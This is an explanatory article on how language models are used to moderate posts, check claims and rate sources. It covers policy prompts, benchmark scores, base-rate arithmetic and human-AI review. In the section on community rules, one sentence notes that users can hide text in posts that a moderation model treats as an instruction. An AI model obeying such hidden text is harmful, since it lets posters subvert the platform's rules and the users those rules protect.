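# Language Models in Content Moderation and Fact-Checking: Replacing or Assisting Human Judgement

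## The tasks, the judges and the ways of combining them

Content moderation means deciding whether a post or an account breaks a platform's rules or the law, and what to do about it. Fact assessment means judging whether a claim is true (fact-checking) or whether a source is reliable (credibility rating). For years people did most of this work, with help from fairly simple software. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and respond to instructions in ordinary language, can now attempt all of it. Platforms and fact-checkers use them, and ordinary users ask chatbots whether rumours are true.

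A platform replaces human judgement when it lets a model's judgement take effect without a person deciding the case, and assists it when the model supplies a draft, evidence or advice and a person decides. Which works better depends on how often the model and the person are each right, and on what the person does with the model's answer.

### One post, three judgements

In an invented example based on a real rumour, someone uploads a short video captioned "There is a case of Ebola in Kansas City", adds that the hospital is hiding it, and links to an article on a site that looks like a local newspaper's.

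Whether a post breaks a rule depends on the platform, because each one writes its own rules, and the possible outcomes go beyond "remove" and "leave up". TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, lists misinformation among the kinds of content that the company may keep out of its recommendation feed. TikTok may also make such videos harder to find in search. A reviewer has to decide what the rule covers, how much harm the video could do, and whether the uploader is spreading a rumour or mocking it.

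Deciding whether the claim is true does not involve the platform's rules. The rumour comes from Emergent, a collection of 300 claims checked by journalists, who labelled it false. In *Believe it or not*, Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues used the rumour in a 2018 experiment on software that helps people check claims.

Judging whether a source is reliable means judging the publisher's habits. One article is not enough to do this, because careful newspapers sometimes print falsehoods and careless sites often report routine facts correctly.

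Whether a post is true often doesn't determine whether it breaks a platform's rules. A post that gives a private person's home address can break the rules even if the address is correct, while a false story about a celebrity's lunch doesn't break them. One judgement can also rely on another, so a mistake in the first can cause a mistake in the second. TikTok's misinformation moderators consult a store of claims that fact-checkers have already examined, and the software that Nguyen and colleagues built used the reputation of each source to estimate whether a claim was true.

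Researchers score a model on any of these tasks against a reference label, a human judgement that they treat as the right answer. Reference labels can be contestable. One of the Emergent claims was that the police officer leading the Charlie Hebdo investigation had killed himself. None of the collected articles denied it, but the journalists labelled it false because the story exaggerated what had happened, so a model that classified it as true would have been marked wrong. A participant in the experiment, who seems to have had this claim in mind, complained of having followed the links, been completely sure it was true, and then learned that the answer was "false".

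### Who judges, and how much there is to judge

Two groups of people have handled rule-breaking. Policy specialists write and revise the rules, and reviewers, many of them employed by contractors, apply them to one post after another. TikTok gives misinformation to specialised moderators with extra training. In a July 2026 history of automated moderation, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) describes reviewers' work as often badly paid and devastating for their mental health.

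Professional fact-checkers judge claims. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects for the Duke Reporters' Lab, down from a high of 464 in 2024. They work in 116 countries and 70 languages (PolitiFact, 2026). Many belong to the International Fact-Checking Network, whose code of principles commits them to nonpartisanship and transparency. Of the 141 organisations that answered the survey for the network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026), 20.4% had faced lawsuits in 2025 and 65% reported harassment. Money is also short. About a third of the world's active projects took part in Meta's fact-checking programme in early 2025, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). Meta has since replaced the programme in the United States with notes from users.

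Source raters are a smaller group. The best-known company, NewsGuard, employs journalists to grade news sites, and its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes how they do it. The journalists apply nine pass-or-fail criteria with fixed weights that add up to 100 points. Not publishing false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level is worth 22 points, gathering and presenting information responsibly 18, correcting errors 12.5, and naming the people in charge 5. Satire sites and platforms full of unvetted user posts get a description but no score. Before publishing a rating, NewsGuard asks any site that appears to fail a criterion for comment. A site that failed both of the heaviest criteria and passed the rest would score 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". The score is a reasonable summary of a publisher, but it doesn't help assess an individual article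 such as the Ebola one.

Users also help as volunteers by reporting posts. On X, they write and rate Community Notes, which are short, sourced comments that appear under a post once raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful.

TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos in the second quarter of 2026, or about 460 million a day, according to company figures in allAfrica's *Kenya*, a news item on TikTok's enforcement report. Even at an optimistic ten seconds per video, reviewing each one once would take roughly 160,000 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. TikTok says it has "thousands" of safety staff, and no platform is going to hire enough people to review every video.

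The company removed about 188.3 million of those videos, and automated systems accounted for 97.4% of the removals. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The number of human moderators TikTok assigned to the region fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

A larger total comes from the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which collects the explanations that platforms must file under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whenever they restrict something. It held 3.8 billion explanations from 367 platforms for a 180-day period in 2026, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. But Kieran Maynard went through the data and found that Google Shopping files the large majority, nearly all of them for product listings, so the total is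 a poor measure of how much speech platforms restrict.

Platforms automate moderation mainly because of volume, but also to act faster and to spare people the worst material. TikTok states that over 96% of what its automated systems removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it. The number of shocking or graphic videos that its moderators had to remove fell by 60% over that year. EFF accepts that automation can spare moderators such material, but adds that the people who label training examples see the same horrors.

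Automated moderation predates LLMs. EFF traces its history from spam filters and keyword lists, through software that recognises copies of known illegal images, to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that 99% of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed was flagged by AI before any person saw it. The pandemic emptied the review offices in 2020, and the automation that replaced the reviewers stayed. TikTok wrote in its filing for the second half of 2025 that it was "starting to use" LLMs. Older software therefore probably accounts for most of that 97.4%, so the figure doesn't measure how well language models perform.

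### From replacement to advice

At one end of the range, the model's judgement takes effect and stands unless somebody complains. TikTok's systems automatically remove a video when they are highly confident that it breaks the rules, which the company says happens in clear-cut areas such as nudity. If the uploader appeals, a person decides. This appeal makes the arrangement "human-in-the-loop", a phrase for any system in which a person can change the outcome of a case before or after the model acts. But the model still replaces human judgement, because no person decides anything before the video is removed.

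The next group of models sorts videos for review. The software scores each video, and if the score suggests a violation but not strongly enough for removal, the video goes to a moderator. Sorting therefore replaces human judgement for some posts and assists it for others. Reviewers can only rule on what reaches them, so if the Ebola video scores low, it goes online without a moderator seeing it. TikTok partly addresses this through user reports and a second look by moderators at videos that are gathering many views.

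A model can also do part of the work on a case. TikTok describes using LLMs that process images as well as text to extract specific claims from a video, such as "there is a case of Ebola in Kansas City", so that a moderator can assess them directly or send them to a fact-checking partner. Models can also draft notices to uploaders or the text of corrections. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, from the civil-society organisation ECNL, reports that LLMs are used in tasks from automated removal to user notification. Fact-checkers have mostly kept to this kind of assistance. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Poynter Institute Releases 2025 Fact-Checkers Report, Highlighting Crisis, Growth in Industry*, they use AI to speed up research, translation and production but make the judgements themselves.

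At the far end, the model only advises. The 2018 system is a clear example, though it predates LLMs. When a user enters a claim, the software finds relevant articles, estimates whether each headline supports or denies the claim, estimates how reputable each source is, and combines these into a prediction such as "80% likely to be true". Each estimate has a slider, so a user who thinks the software has misread a headline can correct it and watch the prediction change. Nguyen and colleagues wanted the tool to follow the steps that librarians teach, so that using it might also train the user. The tool affects only how well informed the user is and takes no action against the claim or whoever made it.

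Better or worse, because advice can be wrong.

### Reliance and discernment

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, review several decades of research on over-reliance and note that the usual definition also covers giving a system a task it should not have. They distinguish over-reliance, which is something a person does, from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, a moderator with four hundred videos left in her shift may accept an answer she does not trust, because checking it takes time.

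One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, a tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including what people see for themselves. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, often develops after people see a machine make a mistake, and it produces under-reliance.

In the 2018 experiment, 113 online workers rated five claims, some with the software's reading of each article and some without. Wrong readings made people's answers worse by more than correct readings improved them. For the Ebola rumour, the software had misread nine articles in ten. The effect of wrong readings may reflect trust in the software. The researchers point out that workers who earn a fixed sum per task might instead copy the software to finish sooner, though they saw little sign of this.

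Discernment is a separate measure, based on what people end up believing. It is the difference between a person's belief in true items and their belief in false ones. Suppose a reader's average belief is 70 out of 100 for true headlines and 40 for false ones, which gives a discernment of 30. If a warning campaign lowers those averages to 55 and 25, the reader believes fewer falsehoods, but discernment is still 30 because the reader has become equally more suspicious of true and false headlines. A study that reported only the drop in false beliefs would make the campaign look successful.

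### The arithmetic of advice

For a yes-or-no judgement, it is possible to say exactly how good a person must be for the person and a model together to do better than the model alone.

Let a be the probability that the model is right. Let r be the probability that the person follows the advice when it is right, and s the probability that the person rejects it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is then 1 − s and under-reliance is 1 − r. The pair can reach the right answer by two routes. Either the model is right and the person follows it, with probability a·r, or the model is wrong and the person rejects it, with probability (1 − a)·s. With only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one means giving the right one. So:

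probability that the pair is right = a·r + (1 − a)·s

In an invented example, a model is right 90% of the time, and a person follows its advice 95% of the time when it is right and rejects it 30% of the time when it is wrong. Their combined accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885. If the person would score 0.70 alone, the model helps a great deal, but the pair is still less accurate than the model alone, which scores 0.90.

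For example, a model might judge 900 of 1,000 posts correctly. If a person then corrects 30 of its 100 errors but overrules 45 of its correct judgements, the number of correct judgements falls to 885.

The pair beats the model only if the reviewer corrects more answers than she spoils, so (1 − a)·s must exceed a·(1 − r). That means s must exceed a(1 − r)/(1 − a), which here is 0.90 × 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.45. The reviewer who rejects 30% of the model's mistakes falls short because she defers to the model, even though she is right 70% of the time alone. If her mistakes were unrelated to the model's and she kept her own judgement when the model was wrong, s would be 0.70 and the pair would score 0.925.

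The bar rises quickly as models improve. With r fixed at 0.95:

| Model alone (a) | Pair, if s = 0.30 | s needed to beat the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.690 | 0.075 |
| 0.80 | 0.820 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.885 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.918 | 0.95 |
| 0.98 | 0.937 | impossible |

Once a passes 1/(2 − r), about 0.952 in this case, a reviewer who overrules one right answer in twenty cannot improve on the model even by catching every mistake. This is the best argument for sorting, because the same reviewer who lowers accuracy on the easy posts adds nine points on posts where the model is right only 60% of the time. Sorting requires software that can identify those harder posts, and a model's average accuracy does not show which they are. In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues told participants that their model was right about 70% of the time. That was reasonable as an average, but the model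 was right about every article on two of the five claims and about almost none on the Ebola claim.

The formula also treats r and s as fixed, which they probably are not. A reviewer who almost never sees a mistake has little reason to keep looking for one, so s may well fall as a rises.

Accuracy also counts every error as equal. TikTok removed about 0.4% of the videos from one quarter, so a model that left everything up would match the company's verdict more than 99.5% of the time but be useless. Removing a harmless post (a false positive) and missing a threat harm different people in different ways. EFF gives the example of platforms deleting footage of atrocities as extremist content, when some of it might have been evidence of crimes.

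The formula also leaves out whether anyone can contest the result. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, hears disputes over platforms' decisions under the Digital Services Act. Of its more than 10,000 decisions, it could examine the content in just under 3,000, because the platforms mostly did not hand it over. The German news site Netzpolitik reported in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that the centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could examine. It found that 52% of the disputed removals were wrong, as were 63% of the disputed decisions to leave something up. These are not error rates for moderation as a whole, because people bring the cases they think they can win. The figures also do not separate human decisions from automated ones. Platforms must engage with the centre's rulings but do not have to follow them.

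The arithmetic also leaves out accountability. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) treats human involvement in moderation as a question of human rights under EU law, and EFF argues that the design and oversight of these systems must answer to the people they affect. On that view, a person might belong in the process even where the arithmetic favours leaving them out, because someone has to give reasons and answer for the outcome. That person would have to actually make the decision, because a reviewer who approves whatever the model proposes has an s of zero and cannot explain the outcome.

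## How a language model applies a platform's rules

The arithmetic of advice starts from a, the probability that the model is right. In content moderation, this probability varies a lot with the wording of the rule, the language of the post, the mix of posts in the test, and who decided what the right answers were.

A platform puts its written rule into a language model's instructions, adds the post, and asks for a ruling. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), who all work at Spotify, named this method in *Policy-as-Prompt*.

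### From the written rule to the action

Suppose a platform bans attacks on people because of their national origin, and a user posts, "Man on the bus called me a dirty foreigner today. Nobody looked up."

Somebody at the platform first turns the rule into a prompt, the text that the model receives as its instructions. The prompt can contain only the policy, or it can also include examples of posts that break the rule and posts that don't. Palla and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, increasingly detailed versions of a set of policies. Average accuracy rose as they added facts and examples, though some categories improved more than others.

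The post comes next, with whatever context the platform's software attaches. The model receives no other information about the case, so if the software sends only the post, the replies and the author's earlier posts don't affect the ruling.

A reasoning model then writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For the bus post, it might write that "dirty foreigner" matches the rule, and then that the user is reporting an insult rather than making one. Other models answer without this step.

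The model outputs a label, such as "hate" or "not violating". It assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, so the software running it can block every continuation except the permitted category names. Palla and colleagues did this to keep the model from inventing categories.

The platform needs a threshold to act on the model's answer. If the bus post gets a 0.7 probability of violating, a platform that removes posts at 0.95 and sends them to reviewers at 0.6 will send it to a reviewer. If the platform lowers the removal threshold to 0.65, it will remove the post, even though the rule and the model haven't changed. Some set-ups return only a label, so the platform can't set a threshold. The platform also chooses in advance whether to remove a post, reduce its reach or add a warning.

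An older trained classifier learns the threshold from examples and never receives the rule itself. People apply the rule to thousands of posts, and training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match their labels. One advantage, as Palla and colleagues point out, is that individual mistakes tend to average out over thousands of labels. A prompt lacks this protection, so one badly worded sentence can affect every ruling.

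### What gets easier and what stays hard

Changing a rule gets much easier. With a classifier, the platform has to relabel old examples, which is often impractical, and train again. With a prompt, someone edits a sentence. (Testing the new sentence takes longer than writing it.)

A reasoning model can also give reasons for its decision in a paragraph that the platform could show to the user or to a reviewer, whereas a classifier returns a number. The paragraph may not describe how the model reached its answer.

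One model can read posts in dozens of languages without a separate labelled collection for each, but it doesn't necessarily apply the rules equally well in all of them. The best evidence comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 540,000 tweets across eight languages from all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet. The study then tested several trained classifiers and GPT-5.1, which got instructions but no examples. Performance was particularly poor in the non-European languages. It was also worse in English than in several other European languages, even though English has the most resources, so more data alone would probably not solve the problem.

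A post is hard to judge when its words alone don't show whether it breaks the rules. Tonneau and colleagues looked at the tweets that the best classifiers scored as most hateful. In the top 0.5%, 38% were merely offensive, meaning they were rude or aggressive but didn't target a protected group. The classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted hate to report it, which is the same problem as with the bus post.

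Irony and coded language can lead a model to label a hateful post as safe. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) tested several ready-made moderation models on posts that people had labelled. In one post, a user claimed to have just seen a woman "masterfully parallel park" and added that this was a first. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma both labelled the post safe, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged it. Llama Guard also labelled as safe some posts built around "send them back". The phrase contains no slur, and recognising it as hateful depends on knowing who "them" usually refers to.

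### Different rulings on the same post

When a language model applies a rule by reading its text, the rule's punctuation can affect the result. Palla and colleagues collected 2,115 text descriptions from a music platform, mostly requests for playlists, which moderators had sorted into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". They rewrote the policy in several styles while keeping its meaning nearly the same. A version with bullet points and sections scored highest, and a wordy one scored lowest.

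More worryingly, two versions with nearly identical average accuracy produced different rulings on the same requests. The version with altered punctuation averaged 78.90% and the one with shorter phrasing averaged 78.97%, a difference well within chance. A company that compared only the averages would see no reason to prefer either version, but its choice would determine whether some users' requests were blocked or allowed.

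Changing the model also changes the rulings. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites earlier research in which different language models often disagreed markedly over the same content. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) describes a test in which four models took on each of the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types before judging posts. Both the model and the personality affected the results, and for almost all the models, disagreement with the human labels frequently exceeded 70% on one dataset. Disagreement that high suggests that the models and the human labellers used different definitions, and that the models also made errors. At least two of the models were small, and newer systems may well do better. Ordinary moderation prompts also assign personas. Palla and colleagues' prompt, for example, opened by telling the model that it was a "helpful content moderation assistant".

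A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which compares GPT-4 and two commercial tools on comments from German newspapers, warns that the output of most of the systems tested can change from one run to the next. The older trained classifier gives the same output every time on the same hardware.

All this makes a ruling hard to explain afterwards, because the cause might be the policy, the wording of the prompt, the model, or some interaction between them. Palla and colleagues recommend logging every change to the prompt and the reason for it, much as programmers do with code. This seems like the least a platform should do, because without a log, an edit to the prompt's formatting can change what users may post and leave no record.

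People are inconsistent as well, of course. The fair comparison is between models and people on the same posts.

### The same dilemmas for people and models

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) compares people with language models using 210,000 artificial posts. Each post looked like a screenshot from X and combined a template with a topic, an author, replies, a number of likes and, in some cases, a slur. Each of 1,854 US adults saw fifteen random pairs of posts next to a policy resembling X's, which bans attacks on people over characteristics such as race, religion or disability, and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate the policy. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, judged the same pairs. Davidson timed the people and measured the length of the models' chains of thought.

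Two posts are harder to compare when both contain the same racist slur than when only one contains a slur, because the slur no longer distinguishes them. People took 31% longer on same-slur pairs, and the models produced 51% to 306% more reasoning. When Davidson averaged the results for each combination of slurs, the correlation between human time and the length of the models' reasoning was 0.85 to 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). For single pairs it was only 0.15 to 0.19, so reasoning length is a decent guide to which kinds of case are hard, but a poor one to how hard any particular case is.

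Agreement followed the same pattern. Where the two posts differed most in offensiveness, the models picked the same post as the person 84% to 97% of the time. On the 20% of pairs where a given model reasoned longest, agreement fell to 51% to 63%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

Even if the models match people on easy cases, the experiment can't show that they are useless on hard ones. Only one person judged each pair and the dilemmas had no correct answer, so two people might also have agreed on the hard pairs no more often than chance. Models and people slowed down on the same cases, but that doesn't mean that they weigh those cases in the same way, or that the extra reasoning improves the choice. The task also differs from real moderation, because a moderator has to decide whether one post breaks the rule, while in these pairs both posts might break it, or neither.

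Davidson and two assistants also read 200 summaries of Gemini's reasoning. When both posts had the same slur, the summaries more often mentioned the topic, the replies and the likes. In one case, Gemini favoured a post with 26 likes over one with 2, reasoning that more people were seeing it. X's policy, as Davidson presented it, doesn't mention likes. But the models were prompted to choose which post to prioritise for manual review, and popularity is a sensible basis for that.

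The summaries on reclaimed slurs are harder to judge. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the insulted group use among themselves, often as a friendly word. When a post contained a slur against Black people, Gemini sometimes noted the word's different meaning in African American English and identified posts by White users. This could avoid a well-known false positive, the removal of Black users' ordinary speech. But it also makes the ruling depend on the author's race, which Gemini guessed from names and profile pictures. Davidson adds that a chain of thought can omit information that shaped the answer, so the summaries may not show what determined the ruling.

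### What the benchmark scores measure

Researchers can compare models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of posts with reference labels. Machlovi and colleagues built one of about 263,000 items by merging ten existing collections and reducing their categories to "safe" and "unsafe".

They reported macro F1, which is based on precision, the share of flagged posts that violate the rules, and recall, the share of violating posts that the model flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model must do well on both to score well. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, and a perfect model scores 1.

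The results were 0.89 for SafePhi, 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.74 for Llama Guard and 0.61 for ShieldGemma. The team had trained SafePhi, its own model, on nine-tenths of the same merged collection. On OLID, a separate collection of tweets labelled for offensive language, SafePhi scored only 0.52, while OpenAI's tool scored 0.73. Most of SafePhi's lead therefore seems to come from training on these particular labels. When a prompt combined several safety rules, ShieldGemma's probability scores dropped below 0.3 and sometimes almost to zero, which is a problem for a method that puts the rulebook into the prompt.

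Some of the labels are also strange. The benchmark labels "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" unsafe. Three of the four models called it safe and lost a point each. A tweet about police firing tear gas at a crowd shouting for peace is also labeled unsafe, possibly because the team gave that label to a whole category of tweets about force at protests. The German newspaper comments have the reverse problem. *Digital Guardians* cites one that calls someone a pig and urges readers to do what people in Bolivia did. It is hate speech under the dataset's own rules but is labeled "not hate speech".

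Better labelling would fix mistakes like these, but not cases where careful people read the same rule differently. Tonneau and colleagues trained their annotators and used native speakers, and still found only moderate agreement about what counts as hate. Agreement was highest on the most extreme posts.

Annotators' mistakes can distort a model's score. Suppose that a considered verdict exists for every post, that each of three annotators reaches it 85% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or about 94%. A flawless model would therefore score about 94% against those labels, and a model that also copied the annotators' mistakes would score higher. Where no considered verdict exists because the rule is ambiguous, the score measures only how often the model agrees with the majority of three people.

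*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) tested two fast models, Jev and Laya. Both accept rules and posts in ordinary language, as an LLM does, but return a choice and a probability instead of text. One of the five tests used 5,658 Reddit comments in pairs. Both comments in a pair came from the same discussion, but only one had broken a named rule of its community. A ruling counted as correct only if it named the exact rule broken, or answered "no rules broken" where that was true. Some versions of the test also gave the models up to five similar past decisions from the same community.

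| System and what it received | Exact ruling correct | Violations matched to the right rule | Harmless comments left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no rules broken" | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort, comment without its thread | 55.0% | 40.9% | 69.2% |
| Jev, rules only | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Jev, rules and past decisions | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Jev, past decisions only | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% |
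| Laya, rules and past decisions | 37.1% | 6.3% | 67.9% |

Jev, given only the written rules, did worse than a system that never moderates anything. GPT-5.2 beat that system by five points, and by 7.7 points with the best available context. The highest score in the table, 58.3%, comes from a version that left most comments alone and failed to identify the right rule in nearly three-quarters of violations. Platforms should not let any of these systems enforce community rules unsupervised.

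Past decisions helped more on other datasets. On sentences labelled under Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies, they raised the share of Jev's rulings that were exactly right from 29.4% to 51.6%. Laya, given only the policies, flagged every violating sentence but got just 6.2% of its rulings exactly right, which is consistent with flagging nearly everything. On 3,689 Bluesky posts labelled only as safe or unsafe, Jev's accuracy was 84.0% without past decisions and 86.7% with them, compared with 70% for labelling every post safe.

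Whether a model's confidence is reliable enough for sorting depends on the test, so a threshold that works for one set of rules may be too risky for another. On Bluesky, Jev reported a confidence of at least 0.8 for 71.9% of posts and was right about 94.3% of those. On the Reddit comments, when given rules and past decisions, it reported that confidence for 41.0% and was right about only 67.6% of those. Laya's confident rulings on Bluesky were slightly less accurate than its rulings overall.

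### One million posts

Half of the Reddit comments in that test broke a rule. Violations are rare on a real platform, so the scores have to be interpreted differently there.

Suppose users write one million posts, and 1% of them (10,000) break the rules. A model correctly flags 90% of the violating posts, or 9,000, and wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 harmless ones, or 9,900. If the platform removes every post the model flags, more than half of the removed posts will have broken no rules.

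In general, if v is the share of posts that violate, c the share of violations that the model catches and f the share of harmless posts that it flags, then:

precision = v·c / (v·c + (1 − v)·f)

Keeping c at 90% and f at 1%, only the mix of posts changes below.

| Share of posts that violate | Correct removals per million posts | Wrong removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced benchmark) | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
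| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.29% | 2,610 | 9,971 | 20.7% |

Every row shows the same model. In the middle row its accuracy is about 98.9%, just below the 99% that a model would get by removing nothing. Companies, including Meta, publish accuracy figures for their own systems, and interpreting those figures always requires knowing which posts were in the test.

The bottom row uses an estimate by Tonneau and colleagues that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged over the eight languages they studied. At that rate, a model that catches 90% of the hateful tweets needs a false-positive rate of about 0.03% for nine in ten of its removals to be correct. None of the classifiers they tested came close to being reliable. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets only with very low precision, and no threshold gave any classifier both high precision and high recall. Newer models may do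 better, but they would need the same low false-positive rate to meet that standard.

The flags can instead be used to choose which posts people review. In the 1% example, reviewers would read 18,900 of a million posts, nearly half of which are violations. At thirty seconds each, twenty reviewers could read them all in one eight-hour shift. The share of violations was lower in real data, where about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of the classifiers' scores. Reviewers would have to read roughly 32,000 of a million tweets to find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in 22. Those rankings came from older trained classifiers because GPT-5.1 returned only a ruling on each tweet, which can't be used to rank them.

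Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranks tweets for human review, putting the most hateful and most popular first. With the number of moderators X has reported, the system would have prevented only about a quarter of people's exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. For English, preventing 80% would cost an estimated 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The team concludes that platforms leave hate online because of how they spend their money, not because of technical limits. That follows if people make the final decisions, but the same data show that technical limits seriously constrain a platform that wants to remove hate without human reviewers.

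### Rules that a community makes for itself

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to the loss of community self-government as well as to the model's errors. In their view, a community governs itself through moderation. Volunteers on a forum write the rules, argue over borderline posts, and revise the rules when those arguments reveal a problem. They learn what a rule means in practice by applying it. If a model takes over that work, the volunteers lose this expertise and the community no longer gets the feedback it uses to revise its rules.

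People may also rewrite the rules to suit the model, replacing wordings it handles badly with ones it handles well. Palla and colleagues share this worry. In their results, the policy with bullet points and sections scored best, which creates an incentive to use that format even though rules that depend heavily on context are hard to put in bullet points.

Another claim is that AI can only draw on the past, because a model learned its language from old text while a community's words keep changing. Neumann and colleagues add that a prompt can't guarantee how a model will behave. The instructions of the company that built the model take priority over the platform's, and a user can hide text in a post that the model treats as an instruction. Since a model can't take responsibility for a ruling, they conclude that it should only assist people or supplement their deliberation.

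This is a short position paper with no measurements of its own. How does it hold up against other people's?

The Reddit test supports a good part of it. Jev did worse with the written rules alone than doing nothing, as one would expect if those rules leave out much of a community's practice. Adding past decisions improved the rulings, so a model can pick up some of that practice. But this improvement depended on decisions made by the community's moderators. If they stop deciding because the model does it for them, the model will have no new decisions to retrieve and will keep applying the norms of the year in which they stopped. Mazzoni and Failla also note that past decisions can carry old inconsistencies and biases into new rulings.

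The objection that language models look backward applies more strongly to the older trained classifiers. A classifier applies a rule as people understood it when they labelled the training examples. A prompt can include a rule that the community adopted this morning, even if the model's knowledge of slang is two years old. Policy-as-prompt is therefore less up to date than volunteers who know the forum, but more up to date than the software that platforms already use.

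A language model can't answer for removing a post, but the company that runs it can, as with a spam filter, so the argument about responsibility is weaker than intended. It matters more whether a user can appeal to a person who has the power to reverse the ruling and can find out why it was made. Finding out why is the harder condition to meet when two versions of a prompt with the same meaning produce different rulings.

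None of these studies measured the loss that Neumann and colleagues fear most. Measuring it would require following communities for months after they adopt a model, and counting how often they still revise their rules and how many volunteers remain to do so.

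## How a language model checks a claim or rates a source

When a platform asks a language model to apply a rule, the platform supplies the rule and the post. To check a claim, the model also needs facts about the world, which the post rarely contains. It can get them from its training, a web search, or evidence that someone has collected for it.

### One claim, step by step

In June 2026, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and Kremlin-aligned outlets and accounts blamed Ukraine. In an experiment with NewsGuard, the US broadcaster NPR asked several chatbots why Ukraine bombed the monastery, as someone who had seen those posts might (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

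The chatbot first has to isolate a statement that evidence could confirm or refute. The user asked why Ukraine bombed the monastery, so the statement to check is the premise that Ukraine bombed it. A model that misses this will explain Ukraine's motives. A model can also mislead the user by checking only whether somebody hit the monastery and answering "true." In this case, every chatbot caught the false premise.

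The model then runs a search. A query such as "Ukraine bombed monastery" tends to match pages that use those words, and many of them will be spreading the claim. Pro-Kremlin networks publish a great deal, and at least one site now uses generative AI to publish even more.

The model then has to select evidence from what it found. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports on a May 2026 study by Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT, in 35% of their answers to foreign-policy questions, though Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model. RT is an unreliable source on who shelled the monastery, but an answer about the Kremlin's position may need to cite it.

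A language model can make mistakes when comparing a claim with the evidence, even when the evidence is good. In an October 2025 study by the BBC and other public broadcasters, Microsoft's Copilot gave the correct date of Pope Francis's death but still described him as the current pope (Sims, *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong 45% of the time*).

The model then gives a verdict, which depends on the options it has. If it can only answer "true" or "false", it will choose one even for a claim about a shelling that happened that morning, when it may be too early for anyone to know.

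Finally, the model gives an explanation for its answer. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied Grok's replies in January and February 2026 to X users who asked whether a post was true. Only 30.4% of the replies named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Giving a link doesn't make an answer reliable either. The broadcasters found that chatbots often gave links that didn't match the source they cited, and Forum AI found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain factual errors.

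If each of the five steps up to the verdict goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five go right only 77% of the time. Older fact-checking software used a separate program for each step, so a developer could find the one that had failed. A chatbot produces a single reply that shows the user only the end of the process.

### Memory, live search and curated evidence

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how much the source of the facts matters by giving fifteen models claims that PolitiFact had already checked. PolitiFact had published its verdicts between 2007 and October 2024. The models came from OpenAI (including GPT-4o and o1), Google (Gemini 2.0), Meta (Llama 3.2) and DeepSeek (V3 and R1). The standard models judged 12,275 claims, and the more expensive ones, with reasoning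 or web search, judged 6,137 of those.

Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it had too little information. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. This is a harsh measure because rating a "True" claim "Mostly true" counts against a model as much as rating it "Pants on Fire".

Answering from memory, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. The team then varied what else a model had to work with:

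| What the model gained | Change in macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Built-in reasoning | about +0.06 where it helped; −0.03 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| Live web search | +0.50 for GPT-4o, +0.35 for GPT-4o mini; a fall for both Gemini models |
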